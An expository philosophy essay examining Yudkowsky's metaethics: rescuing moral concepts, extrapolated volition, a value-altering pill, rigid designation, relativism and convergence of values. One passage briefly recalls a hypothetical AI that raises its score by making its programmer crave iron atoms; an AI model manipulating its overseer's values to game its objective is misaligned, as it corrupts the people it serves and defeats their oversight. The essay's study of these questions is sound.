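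Yudkowsky says that humans probably don't value heat in this way, and he has more serious cases in mind. People worry that nobody can be responsible for a choice that had physical causes, or that happiness is pointless if it is just neurons firing. They ask how anyone can help a person whose wants contradict each other, and whether anything can be right if there is no basic property of rightness. In each case Yudkowsky would look for whatever in the real world best fits the old feeling. Similarly, people who learned that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth had no good reason to conclude that there was no Sun.

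He also suggests a test for a good rescue, which is that it should look like something a person would have taken for granted if she had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told her to despair about them. This test doesn't always favour keeping a feeling. A child who grew up knowing that nobody can cast spells would never have feared witches, so an adult who learns this should presumably drop the fear rather than look for something else to attach it to.

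### Three ways to be after the discovery

Yudkowsky compares three agents:

- The confused agent still has its feelings about warmth, has learnt about the particles, and doesn't know how to fit the two together. It wants to resolve this.
- The agent that has dropped warmth has no feelings about it and doesn't want any.
- The agent that has transferred its values feels about disordered kinetic energy as the confused agent feels about warmth.

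He admits that an agent can consistently either drop warmth or transfer it. Two agents that have settled the matter differently don't want to change, and neither could argue the other out of its position. So a confused agent that wanted only to be consistent would have no reason to prefer either option.

He therefore addresses his argument to agents who are confused, as all humans are at first. He asks people to notice that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere doesn't seem very sensible. He also thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who has half accepted that nothing matters still has the old feelings and may abandon the idea.

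The point about zero is a strong objection to valuing only basic things, because friends, music and children all consist of parts, and V(w) would then be zero for every w. The point is a much weaker objection to dropping one concept. People could stop valuing warmth and still care about their friends. Similarly, a person could stop believing that anything is right and still want to get the child off the railway track.

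Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to keep "right", and he could say that people use the word to question their other values. Someone who merely wants revenge on the Capulets can notice that revenge has drawbacks, but without some notion of what is right, she can't wonder whether she is wrong to want it. She might reply that she can instead ask what she would want after learning and thinking more, but then she is still using Yudkowsky's concept without the word.

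### Using "should" to defend "should"

Yudkowsky acknowledges that even the name of his rule is inexact. Psychologists have found that people's preferences are inconsistent, so humans don't strictly have utility functions. He says it is better to work out some reasonably coherent preferences from the inconsistent ones than to conclude that nobody wants anything.

The word "should" is harder because Yudkowsky advises people that they should rescue their concepts, and "should" may itself need rescuing. A person who doubts whether she should ever do anything can't simply accept this advice. The advice starts from the old, confused "should", but someone who follows it arrives at a clearer notion, based on extrapolated volition. She can then use the clearer notion to ask whether she did well to keep "should", and Yudkowsky expects the answer to be yes. He says one could equally call this reasoning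 circular or self-consistent.

This check at the end can't show that keeping the word "should" is better than dropping it, because both policies pass. Yudkowsky has just said that an agent that drops a value is consistent too, and a person who gave up "should" completely would never think that she should take it back. The check could still have failed, because people might have found that after enough thought they would reject the whole idea of extrapolating themselves.

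Yudkowsky's starting point is easier to defend. A person who asks whether she should stop using "should" is still using it, so he can answer her in her own terms. The advice that she should give up the word seems harder to defend, because once she has followed it, she can no longer think it was correct.

One way around this circle is to use "should" in an instrumental sense, as Lutz (2014) does in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* when advising people who have decided that all moral claims are false. His advice tells them only how to achieve goals that nearly everyone has, such as believing what is true and getting along with friends. A critic could use "should" in this sense to recommend abandoning morality without contradicting himself. So the circle doesn't discredit Yudkowsky's advice, but it gives him no advantage over the critic either.

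Yudkowsky thinks the best justification for extrapolated volition is that nobody knows of a better candidate for the theory people would reach by thinking for longer. He also wants people to keep checking extrapolated volition against their original intuitions, and to be prepared to abandon it if it turns out to have big problems.

### When to go back behind a belief

The rule is meant for feelings people are born with. Explicit theories are different, because people can retrace the steps that led to them. Suppose the people who valued warmth had come to believe that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric made warmth good. Yudkowsky thinks that when they learn there is no such fluid, they would do better to return to the feeling they had before they believed in caloric and attach it to kinetic energy than to look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity.

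His real example is divine command theory, the view that to be good is to be what God wants. A believer who concludes that there is no God could despair, try to save the theory by finding the closest thing to a God and putting that in charge, or return to the feelings that led him to the theory and fit those to a world without God. Yudkowsky says each response is consistent once someone has adopted it. He expects a confused person to find returning to the feelings most appealing, because saving the theory would mean stretching it a long way.

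Some creatures couldn't go back. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the feeling that rightness is whatever the Hive Queen commands, and who also feel that she knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might decide that a queen who knows a lot is good enough, or they might try to build one who knows as much as possible. (He thinks they would more probably just ask the Hive Queen what to do.)

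Alice's belief in private property is a less clear case. She has ordinary human feelings about ownership and about deserving a reward for effort. Her libertarian parents told her, accurately, how much worse the East German economy did than the West German one, and over time she came to believe that property may change hands only by consent. Then she realises that property is made of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the publicly owned air, so she wonders whether anybody can own an atom. She could give up on ownership, or rebuild her views from the underlying feelings. But she could also say that of course people can own atoms, and that she won't worry about exactly which carbon atoms are hers. Her theory didn't depend on any obvious mistake of fact, so she can keep it almost unchanged.

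Yudkowsky doesn't know when a superintelligence extrapolating someone's volition should keep that person's explicit moral theories. He thinks it might reasonably keep them unless that took an enormous stretch. It might instead distrust any theory the person reached by fragile reasoning, or set all the theories aside and start from the person's pretheoretic intuitions. He gives arguments on several sides.

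One argument for keeping the theories is that if the rescue is supposed to leave ordinary morality in place, Alice should afterwards see mostly the same things as right. She is also unlikely to feel helped if someone throws away a principle she cherishes when it contained no factual error. An argument against keeping them is that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. Yudkowsky suggests that most of today's are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose principles for how strongly they express support for some group. If the extrapolation had to respect all these theories, it might never settle on anything.

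Another argument for keeping them is that some of the best things about people are explicit theories, such as the belief that all thinking, feeling beings have rights, which babies aren't born with. Yudkowsky thinks that Christian theology helped to produce the movement against slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. Since he regards that belief as false, this example conflicts with his advice about divine command theory. If people should undo any moral belief that grew out of a factual mistake, they might have to give up equal rights and start again from feelings that often favour their own tribe. He could avoid this by asking what supports a belief now rather than how people first came to hold it. Someone who loses her faith can still oppose slavery because of what it does to slaves.

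The last argument is that the choice should depend on the results. A superintelligence that started only from raw feelings might produce something selfish and angry, while one that kept every theory might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell. Nobody can work out in advance which would happen, so Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at both outcomes and choose. He then objects that an ancient Greek who looked might have recoiled from a future that cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

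These options affect the definition of "right" as well as how to build an AI. In the notation of the last section, each policy on moral theories is a different version of the extrapolation E. Alice's standard f may therefore protect private property under one policy but not another. Yudkowsky says people can only ask which policy seems most appealing in their present state of confusion. Until they choose one, his definition describes a family of functions.

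### Does the rescue concede that moral claims were false?

In 2008 Yudkowsky presented his view of "right" as a discovery about what people already mean. In the parent entry on Arbital, he still says that "right" and the extrapolated function are identical in meaning. But he also says there that if people want to rescue their sense of rightness and keep ordinary morality, they should rescue it onto a logical function. If a confused person could consistently either keep the concept or drop it, it is hard to see how her word "right" could already have referred to one definite function.

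Error theorists, who hold that ordinary moral claims are all false because they attribute a property that nothing has, might welcome this. On the usual reading of J. L. Mackie, that property is a value that gives people reasons to act and doesn't depend on what anyone values or prefers. (*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that Mackie was any kind of moral nihilist.) An error theorist could say that Yudkowsky agrees with him about the facts, and that the word wouldn't need rescuing if it already referred to something real.

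Lutz proposes deciding between Yudkowsky and the error theorist by distinguishing a concept's negotiable commitments from its non-negotiable ones. Suppose an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator exists but never gave Moses the Ten Commandments. People would say that God exists and that believers were wrong about one thing he did. But if the creator weren't good, Lutz says, it wouldn't be God. If the only commitment of "right" that turns out to be false is negotiable, Yudkowsky has improved people's understanding of morality. If it is non-negotiable, the error theorist is correct, and Yudkowsky has changed the subject.

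Lutz, an error theorist, is willing to change what moral words mean. In his example, Rachel sees a news report about a serial killer and asks her friend Errol whether it isn't awful. Errol believes that nothing is morally awful. Lutz thinks Errol can still say yes, as long as he means only that he strongly disapproves. Jaquet (2020) objects in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* that this is just a way of abolishing morality. Errol might as well invent a new word, "rong", and nobody thinks a word's spelling could make it a moral word. If universal reasons are non-negotiable, the same objection applies to Yudkowsky, although his replacement is better than Errol's, because Errol's sentence would become false if he stopped disapproving of murder, whereas on Yudkowsky's account murder would still be wrong.

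Yudkowsky thinks the missing commitment is negotiable. To support this, he imagines a hunter-gatherer who has never discussed metaethics. She feels that some acts are right, but she has no opinion about whether this feeling must correspond to an irreducible property that would compel every intelligent agent. If she had grown up believing that her feeling tracked a logical function, she wouldn't be disappointed. *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* (Kalf 2018) discusses a similar point made by Mark Johnston. Johnston accepts that ordinary people picture values as independent of human responses, but he argues that this picture doesn't guide them when they decide what to call good, so they can give up the picture and keep the concept.

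However, people can be committed to something they have never put into words. Children, for example, follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. If the hunter-gatherer condemns a thief from another tribe without caring what the thief wants, she may already be treating him as having a reason not to steal. In the same entry, Yudkowsky also says that many people seem to feel instinctively that rightness must be irreducible and compelling, and in the parent entry he calls the demand for universal persuasion a pretheoretic intuition. He can reply that people may have an intuition without insisting on it, but then the hunter-gatherer is weaker evidence.

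The heat example can't settle the question, because the rule applies only once people know that the thing they value consists of something else. Kalf describes a case where the rule doesn't apply. People could decide that from tomorrow "witch" will mean a marginalised woman who wears black. There would then be witches, but nobody would conclude that the witch-hunters had been telling the truth. An error theorist thinks that rightness is like witchcraft, and Yudkowsky thinks it is like heat. Yudkowsky's comparison is better. The new meaning of "witch" leaves out magic, which was the point of the accusation. Under his function, people can still be wrong about morality and learn about it, and the same things count as good. But the function still leaves something out, whereas particles do everything that heat does.

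The answer may differ between speakers, as Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked LessWrong in 2011 to explain Yudkowsky's view, suggests in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. If somebody uses "sound" to mean messenger fairies flying through the ether, there are no sounds in his sense, but this is no problem for people who mean something else by the word. Likewise, a philosopher who insists that "wrong" must mean "gives every possible agent a reason not to" may be saying something false whenever he calls an act wrong, even if someone who means something else by "wrong" may truthfully say the same of that act.

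For most people, the meaning of "right" was probably never settled in enough detail to make either side correct. "Jade" is a similar case. Chemists discovered in the nineteenth century that the stones people called jade were two different minerals. People went on using the word for both, but nothing in their earlier use ruled out keeping it for only one. It would be absurd to say that every earlier claim about jade was false, but it would also be an exaggeration to say that "jade" had always meant exactly those two minerals. If "right" is like this, Yudkowsky doesn't have to accept that ordinary moral claims were all false. But he does have to give up part of what he said in 2008, because the word didn't yet refer to one particular computation.

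## Would a pill that changed your values change what is right?

Yudkowsky has always held that people can't make something right by changing what they want, though the meaning of "right" may be as loose as that of "jade". His test case is a pill that makes people want to kill. Killing stays wrong in every version of his view, but his reasons differ.

### The pill in each version

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that a pill that changed his values would not change what is right, because "right" takes only a situation as input. He compares it with "sexy", which can be a function of both an admirer and the person admired, so that the answer depends on the admirer's taste. A speaker can also use "sexy" to mean one particular taste, which Yudkowsky labels Sexiness_20934, and apply it to everybody. He uses "right" in this second way. If he killed people after taking the pill, he writes,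 "something other than morality would be controlling my actions".

Yudkowsky's 2011 example of Gary also used a pill, but wedrifid's objection showed that Gary's refusal to take it proved little. Another reader then suggested asking Gary whether he wishes his parents had given him the pill as a small child. Presumably he doesn't, even if it would have given him a lifetime of easily satisfied preferences. This shows that Gary doesn't want just any preferences satisfied. But his answer could still be based on his present preferences, because the pill would have made him less likely to bring about what he now wants.

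Yudkowsky claims in *By Which It May Be Judged* that no physical change could make it good to kill babies. This covers the killing pill, though the essay doesn't mention it, because a pill physically changes the brain. In 2008 he derived his verdict on the pill from what "right" means, whereas in 2012 he uses verdicts like the one about killing babies as premises to argue that morality must be logical.

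In the Arbital entry, the pill makes people think it is right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. Yudkowsky warns against reasoning that the murders will be all right once you have taken it, "so this is a great pill to take". He also deals with an ambiguity he had left open before. His definition of "right" now mentions the speaker's brain, so he has to say whether he means the brain as it is or as the pill would make it.

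Yudkowsky answers that rightness is a "logical constant" for each person at a given moment. It is "analytically identified" with the result of extrapolating that person's actual brain, but it doesn't depend on how that brain might have been. This is like copying a price in a spreadsheet by pasting the number instead of a link to the original cell, so that the copy stays the same when the original changes.

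### Which brain sets the standard?

Let Ext(b) be the standard that results from extrapolating a brain b. Let a be the speaker's actual brain, and let b_s be the brain he has in an imagined situation s. The definition then has two possible readings:

fixed reading: value of s = Ext(a) applied to s

shifting reading: value of s = Ext(b_s) applied to s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a killing scores −100 by the standard of the speaker's actual brain and +10 by the standard of the brain the pill would give him. If nobody dies, the score is 0 by both.

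| What happens | Fixed reading | Shifting reading |
|---|---|---|
| No pill, and nobody dies | 0 | 0 |
| No pill, and he kills someone | −100 | −100 |
| He takes the pill and kills someone | −100 | +10 |

On the shifting reading, the speaker does best to take the pill and kill someone. Yudkowsky warns against this reasoning, which has the same fault as the AI he imagined in 2008, which could raise its score by making its programmer crave iron atoms. On the fixed reading, the speaker should refuse the pill and, if he thinks somebody might slip it to him, ask a friend to lock up the knives.

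The two readings agree whenever the speaker keeps his actual brain, so ordinary moral arguments seldom reveal which one a person has in mind. They can also agree when the pill is weak. It might give him only an urge to kill, which he would reject once he understood its source and thought about his victims. Extrapolation would then undo the pill's effect, and both brains would give −100.

### Is the fixed reading rigid designation?

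In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky declined Richard Chappell's label, "rigid designator", which he took to mean that words have some built-in power to refer. He says that someone who thinks of Euclidean geometry on hearing the sound "num-berz" isn't doing anything false, because they have only attached the sound to a different logical thing. He calls words just "window dressing" and says he cares about "the logical entity of fairness", not the word "fair". He doesn't accept designation as a third ingredient of the world beside physics and logic, so he isn't very interested in it unless somebody reduces it to something else.

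One commenter, the philosopher tristanhaze, pointed out that this misuses the term, which philosophers apply to expressions rather than sounds. An expression is rigid if, as people use it in a particular language, it keeps the same reference in every situation they imagine. He thought it natural to count "is fair" as rigid, because people use it to attribute the same property in every imagined situation. He contrasted this with "possesses my favourite property". A pill could change which property is someone's favourite, so this phrase behaves like "right" on the shifting reading.

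Philosophers disagree about how to apply the idea to words like "fair". In *Rep Critics of Beyond Rigidity* (2023), Scott Soames distinguishes "blue", which always designates the same colour, from "is blue", which applies to different objects in different possible situations. Similarly, "is right" applies to different acts in different situations. For example, flipping the switch is right only if there is a child on the track. So on the fixed reading, the standard stays constant, but the acts that meet it can vary.

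Kripke's example of the metre shows how an object can give a word its meaning without continuing to control that meaning. Suppose people define "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. If someone had heated the stick just before, it would have been longer than a metre, but the metre would have been the same length, because the word stands for the length the stick actually had. On the fixed reading, the speaker's brain is like the stick and the pill is like the heat. The brain doesn't justify the standard it picks out. In *Seq Rerun No License To Be Human*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay of 20 August 2008, a reader took him to mean that an act isn't moral merely because it is the human thing to do.

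Frank Jackson and David Chalmers helped develop two-dimensional semantics, a general treatment of such cases. It separates two ways of thinking about an imagined situation, such as one in which the clear liquid in rivers isn't H2O. If people treat the situation as a way things might have been, they keep the actual meaning of "water" and say that those rivers would contain no water. If they suppose instead that this is how things really are, and that chemists have been wrong all along, they say that water has turned out not to be H2O.

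The pill case works the same way. On the fixed reading, a speaker who imagines being given the pill still judges by his present standard, so killing scores −100. But if he supposes that somebody actually gave him the pill years ago, then his present standard is that of the brain the pill altered, and killing scores +10.

This also explains how Yudkowsky can identify rightness with the result of extrapolating someone's brain and still deny that a different brain would have changed what is right. Most analytic truths hold in every possible situation. For example, there couldn't be a married bachelor. But "I am here" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. On Yudkowsky's theory, "what is right is what my extrapolated brain would favour" is also true whenever anyone says it, but if the speaker's brain had been different, its extrapolation might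 have favoured something that wasn't right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, Kripke argued that a true identity between two rigid designators must be necessarily true. So if "right" rigidly designates the standard f, right could not have been some other standard, though the speaker's brain might not have led to f.

So the fixed reading is rigid designation in the usual sense, and Yudkowsky rejected something else in 2012. He came close to accepting this in the comments. Someone explained that a person's desires could settle which things "right" refers to without being what morality is about. Yudkowsky replied that this all sounded good, but he asked for a way to say it without the word "reference", which he thought must reduce to something more basic. That is a fair request from someone who thinks everything meaningful reduces to physics and logic,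 but it is not an objection to calling the view rigid designation. In the wiki entry, he himself explains the pill by asking which logical object people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky has a better reason to think that the label adds little. "The sum of two and two" is rigid because the answer couldn't be anything but four. Suppose a programmer wrote out Yudkowsky's entire brain state as a list of numbers and gave it to a fully specified extrapolation program. The output would be a mathematical fact, and no pill could alter it. But somebody would still have to decide whether "right" is short for this calculation, with the list of numbers included, or for "whatever my brain extrapolates to". That is a question about the word, which Yudkowsky says he doesn't care about.

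### After the pill

Yudkowsky says the constant is fixed for a person "at that particular moment in time". Before the man swallows the pill, his word "right" refers to Ext(a). Afterwards his actual brain is the pill brain, p, so his word seems to refer to Ext(p), which scores killing at +10. When he says that killing is right, he speaks truly in his new language. Chappell had said the same of a version of himself with a killer's desires.

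Yudkowsky says that the new self wants to do "something other than what is right". This is true in the language the man spoke before the pill, but the new self can say the same about the old one in his own language. Neither can truthfully say that the pill changed what is right, because killing scores the same under each standard as it always did. Only what the word "right" refers to has changed. Similarly, if people redefined the metre every morning as the current length of the stick, heating the stick overnight would make them use a longer metre today, but the length they called a metre yesterday would be the same as before.

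A pill that somebody has already taken is more troubling. One reader raised a large-scale version of this case in 2011. If a paperclip maximizer changed everyone to value only paperclips, an AI that extrapolated their values would conclude that it should make paperclips. The reader thought some information about morality might still be recoverable from history or human DNA. But on the wiki's definition, this information would be about an older constant that nobody alive would mean by "right".

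Finding out that he had taken the pill might not help a man either. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes love and the appreciation of beauty as an accidental gift from natural selection, and he doesn't think their unattractive origin is a reason to reject them. The man could likewise decide that getting his new values from a pill is no reason to reject them.

### Corruption and growth

People often change their minds about morality without taking pills. Someone who gives up a plan for revenge after a long talk also has a slightly different brain afterwards. If every change to a brain can produce a new constant, it isn't obvious why the talk should count as an improvement and the pill as a disaster.

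Yudkowsky's definition provides at least a partial answer, because extrapolation already takes account of the arguments that would persuade a person. The case against revenge was therefore part of the man's standard before he heard it. The talk brings his opinions closer to that standard, whereas the pill replaces it. This suggests a test for any change that turns a brain b into a brain c:

- If Ext(c) = Ext(b), and the person's opinions are now closer to that standard, the change is growth.
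- If Ext(c) differs from Ext(b), the change has given the word "right" a new reference, and by the old standard it may be corruption.

Yudkowsky gave Toby Ord a similar answer in 2008. He said that if someone's preferences change in a way that their original moral question allowed for, they have made moral progress within the same frame of reference. But if an unfriendly AI reprograms their brain, he said, it has harmed them, and something other than "should" directs their actions from then on.

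The test explains regret well. Suppose a woman of thirty says she was wrong at twenty to think it was fine to eat cows. If her constant hasn't changed, she was mistaken by the standard she was already using at twenty. If it has changed, what she said at twenty may have been true in the language she used then, and she has only started to apply a different standard.

It also helps with Ord's example of a person whose values change twice, who approves of each change as it comes but would have condemned the final result at the start. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization. If neither change alters the constant, Yudkowsky is right, because the first and third sets of values have the same extrapolation, and the person would have been wrong by his own standard to condemn the result. But people can approve of a change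 without foreseeing where it will lead, so the second set of values might have a different extrapolation from the first. In that case Yudkowsky has no reason to call the result progress.

The answer depends on which changes the extrapolation includes. If it included the effects of pills, Ext(a) might already favour killing. When a commenter pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2008, he said that he approved of learning a new fact and disapproved of someone giving him a drug. But he admitted that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust others to tell him true facts. That same month, he also wrote that if neurological damage had affected his ability to care about other people, he would take a pill to repair it. So whether a change in values counts as corruption or growth can't depend only on whether a drug or an argument caused it.

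In the Arbital entry, the distinction depends on conditions that each person would endorse. These conditions rule out the pill that makes someone want to kill for nearly everyone, because hardly anyone thinks that taking a pill could be a good reason to kill. They would also allow Yudkowsky to accept the pill that repaired his concern for others, as long as he endorsed the repair.

Ord raised a harder case by asking whether it matters if a person strongly opposes any change to her values. Yudkowsky replied that fundamentalists may insist on never changing, and their own conditions would then exclude almost every argument. He said that responding to facts is always valid, but acknowledged that this was his own moral judgement. If he builds that judgement into everyone's extrapolation, the extrapolation no longer relies only on each person's own standards.

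Growing up is another difficult case. An eight-year-old girl may find kissing disgusting and a few years later want it very much, mainly because of hormones rather than an argument. If her extrapolation leaves this change out, adolescence could count as corruption under the test. She might endorse the change if she knew how much love would matter to her later. But before taking the pill, the man could likewise learn how much he would enjoy killing, and this shouldn't count in the pill's favour. Yudkowsky could point out that the girl already values closeness to other people, while the man already cares about the people he would kill. This is a sensible distinction, but it works only for people whose present values are reasonably good.

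The order in which a person meets fair arguments can affect what she ends up valuing. Suppose a woman would give up meat for good if she read one book first, but would keep eating it if she read another first. For an AI, Yudkowsky suggested considering all the orders together and seeing how far the results agree. Before she reads either book, her extrapolation has to cover both outcomes, but after she reads one, it may cover only one outcome. If so, her constant has changed even though nobody has corrupted her.

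The test also gives a different answer after the pill. If a friend offers the man an antidote, he will judge by his new standard that taking it would be corruption. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky asked whether people would be justified in forcing a psychopath to take a pill that made him more human, but he left the question for a separate essay. The friend could decide by his own standard that he ought to force the antidote on the man, but might have no argument the man would accept.

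Yudkowsky could avoid some of this by giving up the idea that "right" gets a new constant at every moment. According to Kripke, people who learn a name from others usually intend to use it for the same person, so the name keeps its reference even when their beliefs about that person change. Someone could similarly intend to keep using "right" for whatever he meant by it yesterday. After taking the pill, he could then truthfully say that killing is wrong but that he wants to do it. This is closer to how people ordinarily talk about corruption. But the standard would have to come from some earlier time, perhaps his childhood, and he would be stuck with whatever his mind at that age extrapolates to. Using his present brain avoids that problem, but then a strong enough pill can change what he means by "right".

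## Whose values fix what is right, and what if people differ?

On Yudkowsky's definition, the standard of right and wrong comes from the speaker's brain, and brains differ between people. In 2008 he mostly wrote as if all humans shared one standard, but in the wiki entries each speaker has their own.

### From a shared standard to a personal one

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky hoped healthy human brains would agree about morality, but he didn't claim they had to. Within days Richard Chappell raised an objection about disagreement, which he repeated in 2011. If Bob says abortion is wrong, and means only that it breaks the norms of his own morality, Sally doesn't contradict him when she says it isn't wrong.

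Yudkowsky answered in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (August 2008) that moral disagreement and moral error were among the main things that had led him to his theory. He agreed that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer have nothing to disagree about, but he thought it extreme to say this about another human being. He argued that even a psychopath shares a standard with other people if he would choose to be cured once he knew all the facts, but admitted that some psychopaths might refuse.

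So in 2008 he presumed that Bob and Sally were arguing about one question, but his definition didn't guarantee it. He had been more doubtful four years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), where he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of morality. There he described the right answer as the one he himself would give if he knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther with you all", which made the standard his own but gave other people a part in forming it.

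Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes explicit that what is right is fixed for each speaker. Yudkowsky calls it unlikely there that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, whereas in 2008 he presumed the opposite. The underlying theory changes much less, since it always based the meaning of "right" on the speaker's mind.

Before the wiki entries, readers could easily miss this. In the comments on *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics*, one reader gave each species its own function. Humans had morality, while the pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles, had primality. The reader thought morality would not be subjective even if Alice's values differed from the human function. On the wiki's definition, though, Alice's word "right" would refer to her own function. The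 same uncertainty came up in replies to ChrisHallquist (2013), *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* The user Ishaan explained that Yudkowsky defines "good" by what humans would want after extrapolation. Someone asked whether he meant individual humans or humanity, and Ishaan replied that he was being ambiguous because Yudkowsky had been.

### Alice, Bob and the cows

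Suppose Alice says that eating cows is wrong and Bob says that it isn't. On the wiki's definition, Alice is talking about the standard that her own mind extrapolates to, and Bob is talking about his. Neither of them knows what these standards imply, so there are four possibilities:

| Alice's standard | Bob's standard | Who is speaking truly? |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns eating cows | Condemns it | Only Alice |
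| Permits it | Permits it | Only Bob |
| Condemns it | Permits it | Both |
| Permits it | Condemns it | Neither |

If both standards condemn eating cows, Bob is mistaken, perhaps because he thinks cows feel no pain, and Alice may be able to show him his mistake. If both standards permit it, Alice is mistaken. In the last row, each of them has misjudged their own standard, and after enough thought they would swap sides.

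When Alice's standard condemns eating cows and Bob's permits it, they mean different things by the same word. Yudkowsky listed this as one source of disagreement in 2012. Alice and Bob still disagree in one sense, because she wants to close the slaughterhouses and he doesn't. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude rather than in belief. Yudkowsky could therefore tell Chappell that Bob and Sally do disagree, much as two friends do when they want to eat at different restaurants. But Chappell thought that one of them was denying what the other had said, and neither is if they mean different things by the word.

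Alice and Bob can usefully argue about beef even if their standards aren't identical. The standards might differ on abortion but agree on beef. Alice and Bob would then mean different functions by "wrong", but one of them would still have to change their mind about beef. But if beef is wrong by Alice's standard because cows suffer and by Bob's because cattle warm the climate, her best argument may not persuade him. Overlap between standards matters because hardly any two people are likely to have exactly the same function, yet Yudkowsky gives no way to measure it.

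Alice and Bob can't tell which row of the table describes them, so the 2008 presumption is still good advice. If they decide too early that they have nothing to argue about, they won't discover their mistakes.

### Is this relativism?

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of relativism. In the first, whether Bob does wrong depends on his own standard or his culture's. Yudkowsky rejects this, because in his theory a speaker applies the same function to everyone. In the second, the truth of a moral sentence depends on the standard of whoever says it. Yudkowsky's theory is relativist in this sense, since Alice may speak truly when she says that Bob does wrong by eating a steak, and Bob may also speak truly when he says that he doesn't.

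He could reply that only the word is relative. When Alice says "I'm hungry" and Bob says "I'm not", nobody concludes that hunger is a matter of opinion. But everybody knows that "I" refers to whoever says it, whereas people who argue about cows usually think they're talking about the same thing, and would be surprised to learn that they had both been right.

How relativist the theory is therefore depends on how much people's extrapolated values differ. If all humans' extrapolated values agreed, the theory would be relativist only about paperclip maximizers and other alien minds. Otherwise, two people could disagree about whether eating a steak is wrong and both be right.

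### What if a person's values don't cohere?

The personal definition also assumes that extrapolating one person produces a definite standard. Yudkowsky had identified "right" with the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent the extrapolation is coherent. Wei Dai objected on LessWrong in 2011 that a typical human's morality might have no coherence. "Right" would then refer to nothing, though Wei Dai thought it should still mean something in such a world.

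Yudkowsky asked what it should mean there. Wei Dai said he didn't know, but that following his current preferences would be better than following nothing, so "nothing" couldn't be the correct answer. He added that otherwise an AI built to do what is right would do nothing, and "it's right for me to save that child" would be empty, although he was sure he meant something by it. The user TheOtherDave answered that a believer can say just as sincerely that God commanded him to save the child, and that his sincerity is no evidence that God exists. This is fair, but Yudkowsky could hardly use it, since he wants to show that "right" does refer to something.

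Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought that Wei Dai was taking coherence too seriously. He said that people want to improve their minds in the right way, and that looking for coherent results is only a rule of thumb for doing so. In his view, if someone's values develop incoherently, that is a problem only if an error caused it, and the person can then correct the error. Wei Dai replied that this was Nesov's own theory and not Yudkowsky's, which needs fixed definitions of extrapolation and coherence. Wei Dai was right, because a rule of thumb for finding what is right can't also define it.

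On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that if people's extrapolated wishes are incoherent on some issues, an AI should not intervene on those issues. It should stop paperclip maximizers from eating people, since nearly everyone would want that, but let people choose their own pizza toppings. If the wishes seem incoherent on every issue, the designer has probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them.

He also considers one person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but a friend could still help her. The friend could offer all three toppings at once, work out which one she would enjoy most, or let her choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. The friend could also explain that her preferences run in a circle and see what she then asks for. It would be absurd to refuse her any pizza until her preferences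 were consistent.

This is a sensible account of how to help someone, and it answers most of Wei Dai's worry about an AI that does nothing. Yudkowsky had planned for that outcome in 2004. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", with the AI calling a programmer or shutting itself down.

It doesn't say what the word "right" refers to when someone's values are partly incoherent. One answer is to let the word have gaps. Suppose a person could reasonably reflect in several ways, which lead to the standards f_1, f_2, … f_n. Then

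x is right if every f_i favours x

x is wrong if every f_i condemns x

and otherwise there is no fact about whether x is right or wrong. Some philosophers treat vague words such as "bald" in this way. On this proposal "right" would be empty only if the standards agreed about nothing, not even about saving the child on the railway track, which is hard to believe of almost anyone. Yudkowsky's phrase "to whatever extent" suggests that he could accept it. But then some moral questions have no answer, and whether to eat cows could be one of them for Alice alone, before Bob says a word.

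### Would people's values converge?

Agreement between people is harder to defend. In the 2013 discussion, Luke Muehlhauser said he was still confused. He thought *By Which It May Be Judged* had shown that something like moral realism was possible in a universe of physics and logic. But Yudkowsky also seemed to be saying that it was true, and Muehlhauser couldn't find an argument that it was. It might be true if people's values would strongly converge once they had better information and time to remove contradictions, but he said nobody had really argued that they would.

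ChrisHallquist suggested that Yudkowsky expected convergence only among psychologically normal humans, and pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. The essay argues that a complex organ needs many genes that work together, and that evolution can build one only if nearly everybody has all of those genes. People therefore have the same basic brain machinery, just as they all have hearts. This is a good reason to expect them to share emotions such as anger and pity, but a weaker reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions about abortion, because people also share the machinery for learning a language and still grow up speaking different ones.

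Others in the discussion treated convergence as an empirical question. Ishaan imagined giving modern knowledge and a life of luxury to a culture that practises human sacrifice. If its values slowly became more like ours, and ours did not become more like theirs, that would support convergence. Another commenter mentioned psychopaths, who make up about 1% of the population by some estimates. He said there is evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy and not a malfunction. If so, Yudkowsky can't set psychopaths aside by speaking only of "neurologically intact" people. Yudkowsky didn't take part in the discussion.

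The wiki's definition partly answers Muehlhauser. If Alice's word "right" depends only on her own extrapolated values, her moral claims can be true even if Bob's values never come closer to hers. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't need convergence to say that there are moral facts, but he needs a good deal of it to say that people who argue about morality are usually arguing about the same facts.

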